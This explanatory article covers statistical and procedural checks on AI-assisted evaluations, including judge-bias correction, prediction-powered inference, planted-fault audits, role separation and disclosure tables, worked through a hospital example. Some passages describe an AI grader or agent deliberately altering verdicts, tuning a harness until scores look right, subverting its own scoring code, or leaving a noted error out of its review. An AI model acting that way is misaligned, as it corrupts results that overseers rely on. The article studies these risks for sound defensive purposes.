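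Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an example in which about 200 human labels produce a 95% confidence interval less than ten points wide. This interval is unusually narrow because the model's estimated success rate is zero and the interval can't extend below that. With the same grader (*s* = 0.9, *f* = 0.3) and an observed score of 50%, their formula gives an interval about 21 points wide. They also tested the method on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers. It reduced the bias for all six models, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

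They also suggest a more efficient way to label, in which the evaluator starts with about ten correct and ten wrong answers, then labels more of whichever kind adds more uncertainty. For Model A, the best mix is about three wrong answers for every four correct ones, whereas a random sample would have three wrong for every seven correct. The evaluator can't find the extra wrong answers by looking only at answers the grader rejected, because that would make *f* look too low.

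Sometimes it is better to ignore the AI grader and average the human labels. Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough to make the corrected score more precise than the human average. According to their formula, a grader that is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers has to be right about 87% of the time to improve on the human average when the true success rate is 70%, and about 96% when it is 95%, which is the hospital's threshold.

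### Separate labels for each model

Measuring *s* and *f* once and using them for every model can leave the models in the wrong order. If the evaluator pooled the wrong answers of Models A and B, *f* would be about 0.14, and the corrected scores would be 72.2% for Model A and 69.9% for Model B. The order would still be wrong, and the gap would be slightly larger than before the correction.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much worse case with real models. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro exam collection, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The raw verdicts of one AI grader, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with the same error rates widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded any lead for Gemma.

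The grader could barely distinguish Gemma's correct answers from its wrong ones. For Gemma, *s* − *f* was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. Fiedler recommends reporting this difference for each model, with a confidence interval, and making a weaker claim when it is small or varies between models.

Anchor sets can also measure the errors of AI auditors. In *ReproBridge* (2026), two people checked 818 outcomes from AI agents that had tried to reproduce machine-learning results. They agreed with 88.6% of the rejections Codex made as an auditor, and Codex caught 79.5% of the outcomes they considered invalid. They agreed with a similar share of Claude's rejections (85.7%), but Claude caught only 61.5% of the invalid outcomes. There were therefore about 139 invalid outcomes for every 100 that Claude rejected, and about 111 for every 100 that Codex rejected.

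An anchor set is no better than its human labels, and people can make the same mistakes as the grader. The set gives some protection against strategic influence if the evaluator chooses the sample at random after the grader has finished, because the grader then has no information about which verdicts people will check. But if a grader deliberately changed five verdicts out of 5,000, a sample of 300 would probably include none of them.

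### Combining a few human labels with many AI labels

Prediction-powered inference is another way to use an anchor set. The AI grader scores everything, people grade a random sample, and the evaluator subtracts the grader's average error on that sample from the overall score.

Suppose the grader passes 72.5% of 5,000 answers from Model A, and both the grader and people grade another 300. The grader passes 218 of those and people pass 210, so the grader's pass rate is 2.7 points too high. The corrected estimate of Model A's pass rate is 72.5 − 2.7, or 69.8%.

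Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large samples this is more precise than the correction with *s* and *f*. Their formulas give these figures for Model A:

| Method | Average error | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| AI verdicts only (5,000 answers) | 2.5 points too high | 0.6 points |
| Human labels only (300 answers) | None | 2.6 points |
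| Both, corrected with *s* and *f* | Close to none | 2.4 points |
| Both, with prediction-powered inference | None | 1.9 points |

With prediction-powered inference, 300 human labels are as informative as about 590 human labels used alone. The estimate from AI verdicts alone appears the most precise, but it is wrong, and the apparent precision only makes it more convincing. None of these methods shows which of the two models is better. Even with prediction-powered inference and 300 labels for each model, the standard error of the gap between them is about 2.4 points.

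A refined version weights the AI verdicts by how well they match the human labels. If the grader is useless, the weight falls to zero and the estimate is simply the human average. Fiedler found this version the most reliable of the methods tested. In biology, it ranked the models in the right order but put Gemma's lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

How much labour the method saves depends on how well the grader agrees with people. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68% of chatbot comparisons. If its errors were equally common in both directions and the two chatbots were evenly matched, even an unlimited number of its verdicts would reduce the human labels needed by only about 13%.

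The human labels also have to come from a random sample of the answers the evaluator is scoring. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the anchor set is easier or harder than the test, while the correction with *s* and *f* still works as long as those two rates stay the same. An evaluator who wants to reuse last year's labels may therefore prefer that correction, even though it is less precise.

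### Planting known faults

An anchor set works for short answers because a person can say whether each one is right. In a harness, a report or a long transcript, nobody knows where all the faults are, so nobody can count how many a reviewer missed. An evaluator can instead insert known faults into a copy and count how many the reviewer finds. The reviewer can be a person or an AI system, and should also get some clean copies so the evaluator can count false alarms.

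For the hospital's harness, one planted fault could cut off letters after two pages and another could drop runs that timed out. In a report, a planted fault can be a single changed sentence. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gives the example of a paper whose model was trained and tested on separate data. The altered version says the same data was used for both, although another part of the paper still describes the separation.

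Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the worst, a commercial tool, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. In one case, Litvak had deleted the statement that the authors had reported all their measures, and no system pointed this out. This is a serious weakness for checking AI-written evaluation reports, which may also leave out failed runs or unflattering comparisons.

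The catch rate depends heavily on which faults are chosen. Litvak's first set was too easy for the models to be a useful test. By contrast, when *ProReviewer* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 115 papers that each contained one planted logical error, the best reviewer caught only 27% of the errors. Sometimes it had noted the error in its working log but left it out of the final review.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors, from subtle to blatant, in 30 papers. The best systems caught 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. The choice of model mattered most. With the same one-sentence instruction, GPT-5.5 caught 60% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12%. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10% on clean copies.

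Running the reviewers is cheap. GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents a paper in Litvak's test, or four cents for each error it caught, while the commercial tool Refine.ink cost about $50 a paper. Creating good test errors takes much longer. Litvak went through several rounds of revision and still didn't check all 100 errors by hand.

An evaluator can use the catch rate to estimate how many real faults remain. If a reviewer finds 16 of 20 planted faults and 12 real ones, there are probably about 15 real faults in total (12 / 0.8). But 16 out of 20 is consistent with a true catch rate from 58% to 92%, so the total could be anywhere from 13 to 21. The estimate also assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones.

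Faults that nobody planted may be harder to find than planted ones. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) tested an AI auditor on 110 short, faulty programs written by a language model. Each program passed the tests the model could see but failed some hidden ones. The auditor flagged 11% of them in one reading and 30% in at least one of eight readings, along with 16% of the correct programs. Some of these faults were arguably not faults. Two AI raters judged that 44 of the 57 programs that the first three groups of auditors never flagged had failed on something the instructions left open.

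Planted faults measure a reviewer's honest mistakes much better than its strategic influence, because a reviewer that could tell which faults were planted could report those and ignore others. None of these studies planted faults in an evaluation harness for people to review.

### Separating the jobs

Companies usually don't let the employee who requests a payment approve it. The same separation is useful in evaluation, because someone who can both see the scores and change the harness can keep making reasonable-looking changes until the result looks right. An AI agent can do this too, intentionally or not.

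The first step is to freeze the code, test items, grading rubric and analysis plan before the final run. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers it best practice for people to also review and approve the experiments and a draft of the results report before the evaluator sets up the model for testing. This is a form of preregistration, which means committing to a research plan before collecting the data. If a serious bug turns up later, the evaluator can still fix it, but should rerun every model and publish both sets of scores.

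Dong preregistered every study that used a language model and recorded planned changes as numbered amendments. Five of the hypotheses failed under rules Dong had set in advance. Without those rules, Dong could easily have relaxed a threshold or dropped a hypothesis without readers knowing.

The second step is to exclude the model under test from building its own harness, writing the answer key and grading the results. The evaluator should also exclude closely related models if a good enough alternative is available. As NIST points out, scoring code also has to resist subversion by the model it scores, so the model shouldn't be able to access that code during the test.

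The third step is a provenance log, which records which model or person wrote each part of the evaluation. CrossAudit, the system Dong studied, shows how software can enforce and record the separation:

- It refuses to run if the settings name the same company as the supplier of both the model that wrote the work and the model that audits it. If nobody has named the writing model's supplier, it records that it can't establish independence.
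- It logs every call to a model, with the cost and a digital fingerprint of the prompt.
- It links each passing verdict to the exact saved version of the work and of the auditor's instructions, so that an outsider can check the record without trusting the person who ran the audit.

Evaluators can use AISI's Engineering Playbook, a free guide to evaluation infrastructure, which covers how to audit the requests sent to model providers. A log of these requests would still miss code that an engineer got from a chatbot on a personal account and pasted in.

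Separation can rule out an evaluator's best or cheapest coding agent, and the evidence that it improves accuracy is mixed. When Claude Haiku 4.5 audited scientific code it had written, it caught 47 percentage points fewer faulty programs than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. But Haiku is a small model and may simply be a worse auditor. On the general programs, a stronger Claude model blocked 26 points fewer faulty programs than Terra, but it also blocked only 3% of correct ones, compared with Terra's 16%. When Dong counted every criticism, however minor, the stronger Claude model caught more faults than Terra. These results don't show that the Claude models audited worse because they were related to the model that wrote the code.

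The stronger argument for separation is that it removes an opportunity for strategic influence, which no one can reliably detect from a sample. Separation doesn't remove shared blind spots, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Freezing a harness also preserves any unnoticed bugs.

### Rebuilding the harness and running the numbers

A second team can catch many of those bugs by building its own harness from the written plan, without seeing the first team's code. Both teams then run the same items and compare the results one by one. If the hospital's first harness cuts off long letters and the second doesn't, the results will differ on those letters, and the cause will be easy to find. Comparing only the average scores could hide the bug, because other differences might cancel it out.

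The second harness can be small, since a bug that affects many letters should show up in a sample of 20 or 30. Both teams will repeat any mistake in the plan itself, and if both use the same coding agent, it may make the same mistake twice. Matching results also don't prove that the method was sound. In *ReproBridge*, AI agents sometimes reached the published number by a method that an auditor judged invalid.

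Once a report exists, a program can check that every number in it matches the logs. Dong tested this kind of check on 74 reports with planted faults, and tested a similar program on tables of scientific data. An AI auditor examined both:

| Material | Flagged by the program | Flagged by the AI auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 49 reports that disagreed with their own files | 49 | Not a fair comparison, because the auditor saw the program's findings |
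| 25 reports with the same wrong number in every file | 0 | 23 |
| 140 data tables with a planted fault | 92 | 65 |
| 74 reports with no planted fault | 0 | 12 |
| 140 data tables with no planted fault | 0 | 4 |

The program couldn't detect a wrong number that was the same everywhere. The AI auditor usually could, because it worked out the answer from the code and found, for example, that a result of 1 had become 1,000. But it missed all 20 data tables with duplicated rows, which are easy for a program to find, and all 20 with a shuffled column. Together, the program and the auditor caught 112 of the 140 faulty tables.

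The AI auditor raised 12 alarms on reports that were supposed to be clean. Dong read them and found that eight pointed to real defects that Dong had introduced by accident. Counting all 12 as mistakes would have underrated the auditor.

An AI reviewer does better if it can run code. On Zubeldia and colleagues' astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 79% of the numerical errors by reading alone and 91% when it worked as an agent with programming tools. For mathematical errors, the rate rose from 55% to 71%. There were only about 45 errors of each type, so these estimates are imprecise.

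### What evaluators have to disclose

Disclosure helps readers judge which of the errors above to worry about, though it doesn't correct any of them. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a project from Meta, proposes a 27-item questionnaire, with some items mandatory and some optional. It covers who made the evaluation, what it measures, where the questions and reference answers came from, how the grading works and what the known limitations are.

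When an AI system grades the answers, Bordes and colleagues want the evaluator to name the model, describe its prompt and settings, and report how well it agrees with people or other graders. They also warn that using a model's answers as the reference can make an evaluation circular. But their paper doesn't describe a field for naming the AI systems that wrote the questions, the harness or the report.

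The Network's best-practice document has the same gap. It recommends that evaluators record the logs, the exact version of the code, the model version, the provider and all relevant settings, but not which AI system wrote the code, the items or the report. This is partly because the document is for people who run existing evaluations and doesn't cover building new ones.

In a separate checklist for the statistics, Fiedler asks evaluators to state whether a score is raw or corrected, whether the models shared one set of human labels, and how accurate the grader was for each model.

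The hospital's evaluator could follow all three and never mention that Model A's predecessor wrote the test letters. A short table would fix this:

| Part of the evaluation | AI contributor | Human check |
|---|---|---|
| 200 letters and medication lists | Model A's predecessor | A clinician checked 60 |
| Harness | A coding agent from Model A's developer | A second programmer rebuilt it for 20 letters |
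| Grading of 400 summaries | A model from a third developer | A pharmacist graded 160 |
| Report | The same coding agent | The evaluator traced every number to the logs |

A provenance log lets the evaluator fill in this table in a few minutes instead of relying on people's memories. A real table should also give the exact version of each model, because a provider can replace a model without changing its name.

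### How to spend 40 hours of human time

Suppose the hospital's evaluator has 40 hours of expert time. At six minutes per summary, a pharmacist could use all of it to grade the 400 summaries by hand. There would be no AI grader to worry about, but also no time to check the letters or the harness. A more balanced plan would be:

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Agree on the claim, rubric and analysis plan, then freeze them | 3 |
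| Check 60 letters and their medication lists | 5 |
| Rebuild the harness for 20 letters and compare the results | 6 |
| Remove a medication change from 20 good summaries and count how many the AI grader still passes | 4 |
| Grade 160 summaries by hand | 16 |
| Trace every number in the report to the logs | 2 |
| Reserve for problems | 4 |

If the clinician finds no faults in 60 letters, the true fault rate is probably below 5%. The 20 altered summaries are useful because good models produce few bad summaries, and a random sample would contain too few to measure *f*.

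Suppose the AI grader rejects 14 of Model A's 200 summaries and 26 of Model B's. The pharmacist grades all 40 rejected summaries and 60 randomly chosen passes from each model, for a total of 160. The evaluator first mixes the summaries and hides the model's name and the AI grader's verdict, so that neither can influence the pharmacist.

For Model A, the pharmacist decides that eight of the 14 rejected summaries were fine, and that two of the 60 passes she checked were bad. If the same share of all 186 passes is bad, about 180 are good. Adding the eight wrongly rejected summaries gives 188 good summaries out of 200, or 94%.

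The 95% confidence interval runs from about 89% to 99%, so the evaluator can't tell whether Model A meets the hospital's 95% threshold. Grading all 200 of its summaries by hand would only narrow the interval to about 91–97%, because 200 letters are too few to detect such a small difference from the threshold. If the reserve hours are still available, the evaluator should spend them on adding and checking new letters.
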